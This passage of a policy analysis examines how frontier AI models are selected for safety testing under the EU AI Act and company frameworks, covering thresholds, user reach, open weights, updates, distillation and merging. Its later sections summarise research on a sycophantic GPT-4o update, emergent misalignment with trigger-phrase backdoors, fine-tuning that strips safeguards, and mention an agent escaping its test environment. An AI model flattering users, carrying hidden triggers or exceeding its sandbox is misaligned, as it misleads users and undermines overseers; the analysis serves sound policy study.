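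Even a perfect measure of general ability would not show which dangerous skills a model has. Ivanov's formula predicts an index of general ability, so its close fit is no evidence that two models with similar scores would be equally good at hacking or virology. As section 3 noted, skills other than coding have been hard to predict from scale. thezvi quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which perplexity. Pachocki values perplexity as a measure because progress on it can bring entirely new capabilities. That is a good reason to test a model whenever its perplexity drops sharply, but not to clear one whose perplexity has barely changed.

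### Tests aimed at the danger itself

Screening tests on dangerous subjects should predict better than general scores, but they are still indirect measures. OpenAI's biology tests cover the five stages of making a biological weapon, from the first idea to its release, and include questions such as how to fix a laboratory procedure that has gone wrong. It is harder to measure whether a model meets the High threshold, which is giving a person with basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Only a study of people working in a laboratory comes close to measuring that, and OpenAI lists such studies among its deep dives.

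This difference matters less when the test is only a screen. A model that gives wrong answers about a laboratory procedure is unlikely to help anyone much with it, so a low score is fairly good evidence of low risk if the testers have drawn out the model's full abilities. A high score is weaker evidence of high risk, because a novice may still fail with correct advice. Knowledge tests should therefore produce many false alarms and comparatively few misses, which suits a first stage if there are enough testers for the second.

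A screen also becomes less useful as models improve, because once all the leading models score above the alert level, it no longer helps to choose among them. OpenAI has already faced a version of this problem in its cybersecurity testing. Its recent models had reached High, so it needed harder tasks to find out which of them reached Critical. The old test remains useful for smaller developers, whose models may be reaching High for the first time.

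Perplexity has a related weakness, because nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach. Some of the next words in any text are unpredictable, so the score can't fall to zero. Mint reports that Pachocki expects progress to appear to slow as models approach that limit, while smaller improvements correspond to larger jumps in intelligence. If he is right, a rule requiring a full test after every drop of a fixed size would trigger tests too rarely just as the jumps were getting bigger.

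### Who runs the screen and who sets the alert level

In the Code and in both companies' policies, the developer runs the first stage, although it has an interest in a low score. Even without cheating, a team in a hurry can get a lower score by choosing a modest computing budget or an older scaffold.

Developers usually set the danger levels as well. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, most policies describe dangerous capability thresholds, and developers use evaluation results to judge whether a model has crossed them. OpenAI sets its indicative thresholds before it sees a model's results, which makes an unwelcome score harder to explain away. But its Safety Advisory Group then weighs all the evidence, and OpenAI's leadership can reject the group's recommendation.

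Google DeepMind may move an alert threshold after a model has reached it, if the company judges that the risks are still acceptable and the model is far from the critical level. This is sensible, since a false alarm is evidence that the threshold was too low. The company can also change the threshold if progress is so fast that its safety buffer is no longer adequate, and it makes both decisions itself. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, frontierrisk welcomes much of the latest version but criticises its reliance on internal judgement with limited external accountability. Requiring an outsider's agreement to relax an alert threshold, but not to tighten one, would address much of this criticism and leave the company free to be more careful.

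Quick screening tests can also become a reason to do fewer full tests. In 2025 The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentioned reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's preparedness work, replied that automation had helped it strike "a good balance". He may be right, since automated tests free experts to spend longer on the models that need them, but a company can also use the tests to spend less on experts. Outsiders could judge which had happened if companies published how many models they screened, how many went on to a full test, and how long those tests took.

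The American executive order described in section 1 gives the government both jobs. Outside experts can't check its classified threshold, but secrecy keeps developers from training a model on the questions, as they could with a public test.

Raman and colleagues want many parties to take part in setting thresholds. They point to the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, where 16 companies committed to define the point at which severe risks become intolerable, and 27 countries and the EU said they would work on such thresholds too. Both pledges called for input from a range of trusted actors. Raman and colleagues also warn that a capability threshold does not replace an estimate of risk, and that it can contain an unstated decision about acceptable risk. In the invented example, a company that picks the strict screen accepts roughly one more missed model a year to avoid about nine full tests. The company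 saves money and time, but most of the people a missed model might harm have no say in the choice.

A regulator or testing institute could more easily set the alert level than run the screen, because setting the level doesn't require access to the model. To enforce it, that body would need the score and enough of the test records to see what budget, tools and number of attempts the developer allowed. OpenAI's proposal for shared thresholds could lead to something like this, but PYMNTS notes that Pachocki set neither a first limit nor a date.

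## Should models with more users or a wider release be tested first?

A capability test measures what a model can do, but the harm a model causes also depends on how many people use it. Suppose two models score the same on every test, and each one's mistakes harm one user in 100,000 each year. If one has 100,000 users and the other has 100 million, the first harms about one person a year and the second about 1,000. For some risks, this is a good reason to test the models that reach the most people or systems first, but for others it is a poor one.

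### Harms that add up and harms that one user can cause

Chatbots influence what information people see and how it is framed. In *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a 2025 study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues argue that each conversation may change little, but millions of them can shift what a society believes. Their examples include political slant, gender stereotypes and misleading answers about climate change, which can occur in any reasonably capable language model. They judge such harms less severe than a weapons attack but almost certain to be happening already.

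Dependence on one system is another risk that grows with use. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, describes a hypothetical system that hundreds of millions of people, businesses and government agencies rely on. Someone could make many of its users' systems fail together by tricking it with hostile text on a web page or planting malicious messages in its training data, even if the model had no catastrophic abilities of its own.

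Ranking models by number of users should rank them fairly well by these risks, because the number of users can differ by a factor of thousands, while one popular assistant may mislead people several times as often as another.

With weapons and cyberattacks, a single user can do the damage, so who can get access to a model matters and the number of users does not. Someone who wants help with a virus will look for the best model they can get. If a weak model has 500 million users and a much stronger one has a million, and anyone can open an account with either, the attacker will choose the stronger one.

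### A popular assistant and a restricted model

This example compares two invented models. One is a mid-capability assistant with 500 million users. The other is much stronger, but its developer gives access to only 50 organisations, with 1,000 users in each. The rates in the table are also invented, on the assumption that only the stronger model improves an attacker's chance of success.

| | Assistant | Restricted model |
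|---|---|---|
| Users | 500 million | 50,000 |
| People seriously misled each year (1 user in 100,000) | 5,000 | 0.5 |
| Users who would attempt a mass-casualty attack each year (1 in 10 million) | 50 | 0.005 |
| Rise in an attacker's chance of success | None | 10 percentage points |
| Expected extra attacks a year | 0 | 0.0005 |

The assistant misleads 10,000 times as many people, and no plausible difference in quality between the two models would reverse that.

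The figures for attacks are much less reliable. The assistant's figure of zero assumes that it gives attackers no help at all. If it raised an attacker's chance of success by just 0.001 percentage points, it would cause as many attacks as the restricted model, and no test could detect so small an increase. The restricted model's figure depends on the restriction holding. If one of the assistant's 50 would-be attackers got into the stronger model with a stolen password, the expected number of extra attacks would rise to about 0.1, or 200 times the figure in the table. A model can also do damage with no attacker involved, as the OpenAI agent that escaped its test environment did, and the number of users doesn't indicate that risk.

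A testing body with time for only four tests of 20 business days should therefore divide them between the two models by risk. It could test the restricted model for weapons, cyberattack and loss-of-control risks, and the assistant for manipulation. Ranking the models by number of users would give the assistant all four tests, and ranking them by capability would give the restricted model all four.

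### The user criteria in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act treats reach as a source of risk alongside capability. Under the text on the AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111* page, a model should count as posing systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities or if its reach gives it a significant impact on the EU market. When the Commission considers designating a model that the compute threshold did not select, two of the criteria in Annex XIII concern users:

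- Whether the model has a high impact on the EU market because of its reach. The Act presumes that it does once at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU have access to it.
- The number of registered end-users, for which the Act gives no figure.

The presumption about business users is weaker than the one about training compute, which can by itself put a model in the systemic-risk class. Having 10,000 business users satisfies only one criterion in an overall assessment, which also considers factors such as the model's training data, its autonomy and the tools it can use.

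The figure of 10,000 is also low for a commercial model. The criterion concerns access rather than use, so a model that a large cloud company offers to all its business customers might reach it on the day of release. The criterion would then help little in choosing among the main commercial models.

The European Commission probably could not designate a model for its reach alone. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, and mentions reach only after that condition. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Commission's safety chapter asked the Commission, in their statement on the chapter, to state that the extra duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, similarly wants frontier laws to stay focused on exceptional capabilities and other laws to deal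 with harms from how people deploy AI.

Röttger and colleagues think taking reach into account is legally feasible but leave open whether it is desirable. Considering reach would bring in more companies, and regulators would need expertise in social harms as well as security.

A reach trigger could also lead to the wrong tests. Three of the four risks that the Code requires every signatory to assess are weapons, cyberattack and loss of control. If the Commission designated a mediocre but popular model, testers who spent 20 business days on each risk would spend 60 of their 80 days on risks that had little to do with why the model was chosen. Röttger and colleagues, who examined the third draft of the Code, thought its duties were general enough for developers to include tests for bias. It would make more sense for a reach trigger to require only bias tests.

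### How to count users

Röttger and colleagues define reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model, for example by typing into a chatbot or calling the model from their own software. They exclude people who only read an AI-written article, because counting them would include nearly every internet user.

Under the study's proposal, any company that offers a model to users, whether or not it built the model, would report each month how many people had sent the model more than a set number of requests. A developer's business customer may run an app with a million users of its own, so that customer would report too. Some people would be counted twice, but according to the study, the effect should be negligible.

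According to the study, the reporting threshold would probably be in the thousands of users, which would cover hundreds of companies. Reach might count as a factor in systemic risk only for models with millions of users. There is too little public information on usage to choose exact figures now, so companies would report for several months before the regulator set the thresholds. The study does not settle whether the AI Act allows the Commission to demand these reports.

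Surveys could estimate user numbers without company data, but people usually know which product they use, not which version of the model it runs on.

### Reach before and after launch

With monthly reports, the first full count of a model's users would arrive about a month after release, and a 20-business-day test would end about a month later. By then the median leading model has lost its lead. The delay is much too long for a model that helps someone build a weapon. It is tolerable for bias or unreliable answers, because the harm builds up slowly and the developer of a hosted model can still fix the problem.

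Reach is therefore mainly a trigger for later testing. Later tests have some value of their own because, as the recital also notes, people may understand a model's full range of capabilities better once it is in use. A sharp rise in users would be a natural time to run one of the Code's light tests.

Developers can sometimes predict a model's reach quite well. A company that puts a new model into an assistant with 500 million users knows roughly how many people will have it that day. A plan to open a restricted model to the public also shows in advance that its reach will change. Triggers based on release plans could therefore apply before launch. The recital allows this, since thresholds can reflect how a developer will market a model or how many users it may affect.

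### Openly released weights

Testing before release matters most when a developer plans to publish a capable model's weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) contrasts closed models, which a developer can patch or withdraw, with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month. OpenAI could not have reversed that release. Users can also switch off an open-weight model's safeguards, and nobody can monitor all the copies.

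Download counts are a poor guide to the number of users. An automated system may fetch the same file every day, while a company may download it once and serve a million customers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), from a working group that the state's governor convened, suggests that the websites and cloud companies that host models publish regular figures on downloads and queries. Röttger and colleagues reject downloads as a measure but would also collect usage figures from hosts, ignoring individuals who run a private copy because there are too few to affect a count in the millions. Leaving these people out is reasonable when the concern is bias, but less so when it is misuse, because a careful attacker would want a private copy.

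*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) concludes that developers should set a lower threshold for testing before release when a model will be open-weight. The threshold can be higher for a closed model because access controls and safeguards reduce some of its risk. The advice carries some weight because one of the two organisations behind the framework is Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open models itself. With the invented screens in section 5, a developer would use the loose screen for a model it planned to publish the weights of and the strict screen for a model it planned to host.

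Compute thresholds can miss widely released models. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss-120b before its release in August 2025. On questions about practical biology and troubleshooting, the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's closed frontier model. DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2 did about as well. If the estimate in section 3 is right, both were below the EU threshold, unless later training more than tripled their total compute.

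The case for testing open models first has limits. Most open models are far too weak to justify a long test, and Tse and colleagues apply their framework only to models near the frontier in risky areas. They add that running and modifying the largest models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so the risk of misuse is concentrated among well-resourced attackers. Open release also lets many more researchers look for flaws.

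Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, consider current open-source systems clearly beneficial overall. They suggest that laws might generally exempt these systems unless there is evidence that the systems materially increase a specific risk and that milder measures would not be enough. That is a sensible standard for restricting a release. But open-source models shouldn't be exempt from a short screening test, because someone has to test them to produce the evidence.

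### Selecting developers instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan think frontier AI laws should mainly select companies. Their sample rule covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on research and development of advanced general AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They estimate that five to ten American firms produce frontier systems.

One reason to apply rules to companies rather than individual models is that the leading companies change more slowly than their models. In 2024, OpenAI's small o1-mini outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics, though its training almost certainly fell below the 10^26-operation threshold in California's vetoed bill. A company rule also avoids having to decide what counts as a new model. The developer could regularly report any major new capabilities it found in anything it was training, storing or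 running, and report big decisions as they came up.

Some risks also come from combining a company's models. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a highly capable agent that lacks dangerous knowledge of biology and a weaker model that has it. The two might be dangerous together, but testing either one alone would not reveal this. Ball and Ramakrishnan also warn that if a dangerous property triggers a law, developers have a reason not to look for it.

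Selecting companies instead of models would make the testers' workload easier to predict. A team assigned to one company and testing for the EU's four risks in turn would finish a round in sixteen weeks, or about three rounds a year. Ten companies would need ten teams, however many models they released. Each team would still have to choose which models to examine, so selecting companies would also require a rule for selecting models.

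A company might divide its spending among subsidiaries to stay under the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and bank regulators already know how to see through such arrangements, and that evasion would be obvious among so few firms. They find it harder to answer the objection that dangerous abilities may spread to smaller developers. They expect the largest companies to need special oversight even then, but admit that they have no very good answer for the rest. At the $140 million per model estimated in section 2, a company could train seven models with 10^26 operations each in a year and stay under $1 billion if it spent little on anything else.

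Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025) reports that the Californian working group also cautioned against thresholds based on properties of the developer, such as its number of employees, because they might miss key players. The group thought training compute might be the most attractive option. Arnold and Bernardo also prefer compute, for now, because they think the distinctive risks come from the models, not their developers. Research spending is a better indicator than headcount, since it pays for the training, but it would still miss a small firm with an unusually efficient method.

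California and New York combine the two approaches by adding a revenue test to a compute threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that training a single model above 10^26 operations could bring the whole company under the rules, including the models it uses only internally. Spending and compute thresholds could both miss a small developer that releases the weights of a strong model trained cheaply, so a trigger for open-weight releases would have to apply to developers of every size.

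## How are updates, fine-tunes and distilled copies treated?

Most models change after release. Developers keep training them, give them new tools and sell smaller copies, and anyone who can download a model's weights can modify them. Testing rules therefore have to specify when a changed model needs new tests. The EU has the most detailed rules, which treat a model's original developer differently from others who modify it.

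### One model from pre-training onwards

Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, anything a developer does to a model after the large pre-training run counts as part of the same model, whether it happens before or after release. The Commission defined models this broadly because techniques such as merging, distillation and quantisation (storing parameters less precisely to make a model cheaper to run) make it hard to tell where one model ends and the next begins.

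According to *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a comparison of the draft and final guidelines by the law firm Orrick, a developer's own modifications could have created a new model under the draft. The final guidelines rule this out. This is slightly in tension with a recital of the EU AI Act under which models may be "modified or fine-tuned into new models", although the recital doesn't specify whether that includes changes by the original developer.

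The broad definition stops a developer from restarting the count of training compute by renaming an update. If a company pre-trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and later uses another 3 × 10^24 for reinforcement learning, the model's total is 1.1 × 10^25, which is above the EU threshold. The developer must also assess risk throughout the model's life. But because an update isn't a new model, it doesn't automatically trigger the full assessment required before a first release.

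The definition also lets older models keep their grace period when they are updated. Models on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, and the Commission applies this deadline "throughout their entire lifecycle". OpenAI first released GPT-4o in May 2024, so the model would keep the later deadline however often OpenAI updated it. GPT-5 came out five days after the cut-off and got no grace period. A developer could therefore gain up to two years by building on an old base model instead of pre-training a new one.

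### The one-third rule for outside modifiers

When someone other than the developer changes a model, the Commission treats them as the provider of the modified model, with a provider's legal duties, only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The working test is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For a base model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold is about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, which would take the 10,000 chips in section 2's example seven weeks.

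The threshold is relative because training on the same amount of data takes more compute in a bigger model. A small change to a huge model would reach a fixed threshold more easily than extensive changes to a small one.

Modifiers often don't know how much compute was used to train the original model. If they can't estimate it either, the line becomes a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a base model in the systemic-risk class and 3.3 × 10^22 for other general-purpose models. For the base model in the example, the modifier's line would then be a fifth of what it would be if the compute were known. Modifiers thus have a reason to prefer base models whose developers publish the training compute.

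Anyone who modifies a systemic-risk model enough to become a provider must notify the European Commission and meet the obligations for such models. The Commission's general FAQ says it expects modifiers to become providers only in "exceptional circumstances", and the guidelines say there may be few modifications that meet the test today.

The Commission's reason for the rule is that it thinks the original developer can't reasonably foresee how a modification above the line will change the model's risk. This implies that the developer should foresee the effects of smaller changes and is responsible for them. The European Commission's Code of Practice fits this reading, because signatories must make their safeguards withstand fine-tuning attacks, and their evaluators must draw out at least as much from the model as the relevant attackers could. An evaluator who fine-tunes a model before release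 is in effect testing many later copies at once. Nobody could test every copy, so this seems the right approach, provided that evaluators think of the changes that matter.

The rule leaves some gaps. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25, and another company adds 2.9 × 10^24. The total of 1.19 × 10^25 is over the threshold, but apparently neither company has to notify the Commission, because the first didn't do the extra training and the second used less than a third of the original compute. The Commission could still treat the second company as a provider, since the one-third figure is only indicative, or designate the model as posing systemic risk, but it would have to find out about the model first.

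Fine-tuning through a developer's online service is another unclear case, because the customer supplies the data while the developer keeps the weights. The Commission decides case by case who has modified the model, and control of the weights may be an important factor. If it was the developer, the customer's version is another version of the developer's model, whatever data the customer used.

### What forces a new assessment

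The guidelines determine which company is responsible for which model, and the Code determines when that company must reassess it. In most of the Code, "model" covers all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced ones, those with few or no safeguards and those in wide use. But when signatories compare models to decide whether they need external evaluators, each version counts separately, even if the versions are legally a single model.

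Measure 7.6 is the Code's main provision on updates. Before release, a signatory writes a report for the EU's AI Office explaining why the model's risks are acceptable. It must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined that explanation. The Code's examples include more post-training, new tools and more computing power at the time of use, if they materially change what the model can or tends to do. A change in how people use the model, a serious incident involving a similar model, or the arrival of much better tests can also count. These triggers are far broader than training compute, and they cover some cases in which the model itself hasn't changed.

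When a company updates its report on a model, it must do a new full assessment, including external evaluation unless one of the Code's exceptions applies. If the company changed the model deliberately and plans to sell the changed version, it must finish all of this before putting that version on sale.

Signatories must also update the report every six months for any model that is among their most capable on the market, even if they haven't noticed a material change. Anthropic's own policy has a similar six-month limit. Signatories are exempt if the model hasn't changed, if they will release a more capable one within a month, or if the model is similarly safe to an earlier one for every risk. The limit may matter less than it seems for a company that releases a stronger model every couple of months, because its six-month-old models may no longer be among its most capable.

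Everything else depends on whether the company considers a change "material". Evidence from real use could make this judgement harder to avoid. According to *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* (2026), a German trade article, the AI Office told signatories in July 2026 that the risk assessment can include usage data from monitoring after release.

### Similarly safe or safer models

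The Code excuses a signatory from external evaluation for a given risk if the new version is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model", though the signatory still does its own testing. In *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker called this provision "a pretty broad ranging clause".

A model can normally serve as a reference only if it has been through the full assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has received the report. Models that were on the market before the Commission published the safety chapter in July 2025 are exempt from these requirements. In either case, the signatory must know the model well. Under the Code, a signatory is presumed to know its own models well, but for another company's model it needs everything required to carry out the full assessment, including the weights. There must also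 be no other reasonable grounds to believe that the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

The new version then has to meet three conditions:

- The signatory foresees no materially different way in which the risk could lead to harm.
- The new version scores no higher than the reference, within a negligible margin of error, on light benchmarks of general ability and of ability in the risk area. The signatory may disregard minor gains that don't materially raise the risk.
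- The signatory knows of no difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could materially raise the risk, and has no other reason to think that the risk is higher.

The margin of error mostly determines how strict the benchmark condition is. Suppose a company runs ten benchmarks on a new version that is exactly as capable as the reference. Ignoring ties, the new version has an even chance of scoring higher on each benchmark. If the results are independent, the chance that it scores no higher on any of them is about one in a thousand (0.5^10). Without a margin of error, even an equally capable model would almost never qualify for the exemption.

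A generous allowance would exempt models with real gains. On a 200-question test, two equally good models that each average about 60% can differ by nearly 10 points by chance alone (the 95% range, if their errors are independent). With 2,000 questions, the gap falls to about 3 points. The Code requires a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement error and missing information about the reference. The sensible way to apply this is to count uncertainty against the exemption, so that a company with a short, noisy test needs a clearly lower score. A company that used the noise to dismiss a 9-point gain would ignore the margin's purpose.

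The signatory also doesn't have to give independent evaluators free access to an exempted version after release or publish a summary of the report on it. The signatory must justify the exemption to the AI Office, but the public may never see the justification and so has little chance of spotting a bad one.

If the reference model loses its status, perhaps because an incident shows that its risks were worse than they seemed, the signatory has six months to find another reference model or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped. The newer version can presumably stay on sale in the meantime. The median leading model has kept its lead for less than a third of that time, so many users could move on to something newer before the skipped tests are done.

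### Whether small steps can add up

Suppose a company's fully tested model scores 60 on a benchmark of hacking skill. The company then releases six versions, each scoring 2 points higher than the one before, and treats gains of up to 2 points as minor. Whether outsiders test any of them depends on which earlier model the company may compare each version with.

| Version | Score | If each version can be the next reference | If only fully assessed versions can |
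|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 | Tested | Tested |
| First update | 62 | Excused | Excused |
| Second | 64 | Excused | Tested |
| Third | 66 | Excused | Excused |
| Fourth | 68 | Excused | Tested |
| Fifth | 70 | Excused | Excused |
| Sixth | 72 | Excused | Tested |

If a version excused from testing can become the next reference, the sixth update is 12 points better than anything outsiders have tested. If only tested versions can be references, outsiders test three of the six updates, and no untested version is more than 2 points better than the last tested one.

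The Code doesn't explicitly settle whether a model excused from some external testing can be a reference model, but its wording suggests that it can't be one for the risk concerned. Appendix 2.1 requires a reference model to have "completed" the full assessment. Appendix 2.2, in its passage on lost reference status, describes an excused model as having "exempted and/or reduced parts" of that assessment, which the company may later have to complete. The Code applies the test risk by risk, so a version that skipped outside testing on cyber attack but had it on biological weapons would be a valid reference for biological weapons only.

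A company could argue that a model which properly used an exception has completed the whole process, because external evaluation is required only when no exception applies. That reading is possible, but it makes the words about completing exempted parts hard to explain. Under the Code, signatories are also expected to interpret it in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk, and a chain of untested models works against that purpose. The AI Office could remove the doubt with one sentence of guidance.

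Even on the strict reading, a reference model may never have been tested externally. Models from before July 2025 qualify automatically, and a later model can qualify if its developer looked for evaluators in good time and found none. The older models are a limited problem, since developers can use a mid-2025 model to exempt only versions that are no more capable than it was. A current flagship that went untested because testers were busy is a bigger problem, because its developer could use it to exempt a series of slightly weaker models.

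American medical device regulators have long dealt with such chains. Under the Food and Drug Administration's 510(k) procedure, manufacturers can sell many kinds of device after showing "substantial equivalence" to one already lawfully on the market, usually without a clinical trial. The earlier device may have reached the market in the same way, and the chain can go back to products on sale before 1976, when Congress introduced the current system. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traces one artificial hip back through dozens of earlier devices over several decades. The manufacturer had recalled the hip in 2010 after many patients needed repeat surgery. In 2011 a committee of the US Institute of Medicine concluded that comparison with earlier devices can't establish that a new one is safe and effective, and recommended replacing the procedure.

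The Code is stricter than the American medical device system in two ways. It doesn't clearly allow chains of comparisons, and a reference model loses its status once there are reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. In the United States, a device that its maker has voluntarily recalled can generally still serve as a comparator. Both systems are weakened by having automatically qualified old products when the rules came in. In the device system, small, reasonable-looking comparisons have added up to large changes over decades. This could happen sooner with AI, because developers release updates much faster than hip implant manufacturers do.

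### Small changes with large effects

Several results from 2023 onwards show that a small change to a model often produces a large change in its behaviour, even if its abilities barely change. The examples so far relied on the assumption that a small change to a model produces only a small change in its risk.

In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days after finishing the rollout. The new version was sycophantic: it flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and it could validate their doubts, fuel their anger or encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI blamed a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened another signal that had limited the flattery.

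The update had done well in OpenAI's automated tests, and users in a small trial had liked it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's manner was slightly off, but OpenAI's launch checks included no test for sycophancy, and the company released the update.

If the Code had applied then, its exemption might well have covered this update. General ability hardly changed, and the company didn't know the model's tendencies had, so the update would easily have met the condition about known differences. External testers could have helped only if they had tested the update before release and looked for flattery. Testers assigned to weapons and hacking had no reason to measure it, and a test of 20 business days that started on the release date would have finished more than three weeks after the withdrawal began.

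Narrow fine-tuning can change behaviour more drastically. Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the model wrote code with security flaws without telling the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers, such as claims that AI should enslave humans, about 20% of the time, while the original gave none. The effect disappeared when the researchers changed the requests so that the user wanted flawed code for a security class. Since the code was the same, the model had apparently learned something from the ill intent implied by the original examples.

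The 20% figure comes from questions chosen because they brought out the effect, and the results were weaker on broader sets of questions and in several other models. Betley and colleagues also trained a version that misbehaved only when a trigger phrase appeared in the prompt. This is more worrying for testers, because an evaluator who didn't know the phrase would have seen an ordinary model.

Later work suggests that the effect is common but reversible. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) shows it in models with as few as half a billion parameters. OpenAI researchers found patterns of activity inside a model that seem to control the effect. They also found that training on a few hundred good examples was enough to restore normal behaviour, which is useful to a developer who has noticed the problem.

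Fine-tuning can easily remove a model's safeguards. In 2023, Qi and colleagues (*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*) used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. The model then complied with nearly any harmful request. Training on ordinary, harmless data also weakened its safeguards somewhat, so a customer could weaken them by accident.

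All of these changes are tiny by the Commission's measure. If each of the 6,000 coding examples were 500 tokens long, one pass through them would take 3 million tokens, against perhaps 10 trillion in pre-training. Training compute for a given model is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so the modification would use about a millionth of the compute needed to cross the one-third line. A compute threshold may be a fair guide to how much new ability a modifier has added, but it is almost no guide to changes in behaviour. Whether these cases reach testers therefore depends on the original developer, who has to show in advance that the model's safeguards can survive fine-tuning.

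### Distilled copies

If outsiders have fully tested a flagship model and its developer distils a smaller, cheaper version from it, the smaller model will probably score lower on every benchmark and qualify as similarly safe under the Code. This is a good use of the exemption, since testers' time is better spent on the next flagship. But the smaller model may have weaker safeguards, and the condition on known differences covers this only if someone has checked.

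The harder cases involve small models that learn a lot from a large one and have no tested reference. The EU total leaves out the compute used to train the large model (section 2). Suppose a company trains a 30-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens. At the commonly used approximation of six operations per parameter per token, this takes 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. A large model with 200 billion parameters active at a time writes a trillion tokens of private training data for it, which adds 4 × 10^23 FLOP at two operations per parameter per token. The official total is 2.2 × 10^24, less than a quarter of the threshold, even if the large model took 10^26 operations to train.

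A company that distils a small model from the outputs of a rival's model isn't modifying the rival's model under the guidelines, because it doesn't change that model's weights. The one-third rule therefore doesn't apply, and the company is the provider of its own small model. It also can't use the rival's model as a safe reference, because it lacks the weights and inside knowledge that the Code requires.

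Distillation into an existing open model falls under the one-third rule but will usually use far less compute than the threshold. In January 2025 DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples generated by its R1 model to fine-tune Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama open models. A version based on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model solved about 73% of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition, while Alibaba's own reasoning model of that size solved 50%. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens, generating them and training on them once took roughly 10^21 operations. Qwen's pre-training on up to 18 trillion tokens would have taken about 3.5 × 10^24 operations, so the distillation used about a thousandth of the compute needed to make DeepSeek the provider.

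This evidence is about mathematics, and models of that size weren't close to the frontier in dangerous skills. But it undermines the assumption that a large change in capability needs a large share of the original compute. That assumption is most reliable when a modifier trains on ordinary text, and much less reliable when a better model has written the training data.

Distillation can also pass on traits that nobody would see in the training data. Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, gave a teacher model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A student model trained on the numbers also came to prefer owls. A misaligned teacher similarly passed on misalignment, even after the researchers had filtered out numbers with bad associations. The effect appeared only when teacher and student came from the same or nearly the same base model, which is common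 when a company distils within its own family of models. Evaluators would therefore learn something about the copies by carefully testing the parent, including for its tendencies.

### Merged weights

Merging combines the parameters of two or more models, for example by averaging them, and takes almost no computing power. A merged model's official total includes the compute that went into its source models, unlike a distilled model's (see section 2). Two models of 6 × 10^24 FLOP each are below the systemic-risk threshold, but merging them produces a model with an official total of 1.2 × 10^25, which is above it.

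The result of such a merger may be only slightly better than its parts, so counting this way will flag some models unnecessarily. Leaving out the parent's compute in distillation will miss some dangerous models. The Commission may have chosen these rules for practical reasons, since a developer can usually find out what went into weights it holds, while a distiller may not know how much compute a rival's model took. But the combination is hard to defend as a way to select dangerous models, because distilling from a far stronger model will often add more ability than averaging two similar ones.

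It is also unclear how the one-third rule treats an outsider who merges other people's models. If only the compute used to average the models' weights counts, the outsider never becomes a provider, because averaging uses almost none. If the compute that trained the second model also counts, merging two models of equal size always exceeds one third. The guidelines require the broader count when a developer checks a model against the systemic-risk threshold, but they don't specify whether it also applies to modifications.

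Merging models can transfer bad behaviour along with skill. *Model Merging and Safety Alignment* (Hammoud et al., 2024) found that common merging methods spread poor safety training from one model to the merged result. An outsider could therefore damage a carefully trained model's safeguards by merging it with a carelessly trained one, without doing any training.

### Measuring the change in behaviour

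Regulators could instead look directly at how much a model's behaviour has changed. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues propose this in *A framework to categorise modified general-purpose AI models as new models*, a 2025 study for the Joint Research Centre. Their first approach compares the original and modified models' capability profiles or their answers to individual questions. Their second uses indirect measures of the change, such as the amount of fine-tuning, computation or data.

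The one-third rule belongs to the stand-in approach. Outside researchers wrote the framework, and it is not the European Commission's position. However, the Commission has acknowledged that its guidelines were informed by the Joint Research Centre's collection of studies, which includes the one presenting the framework.

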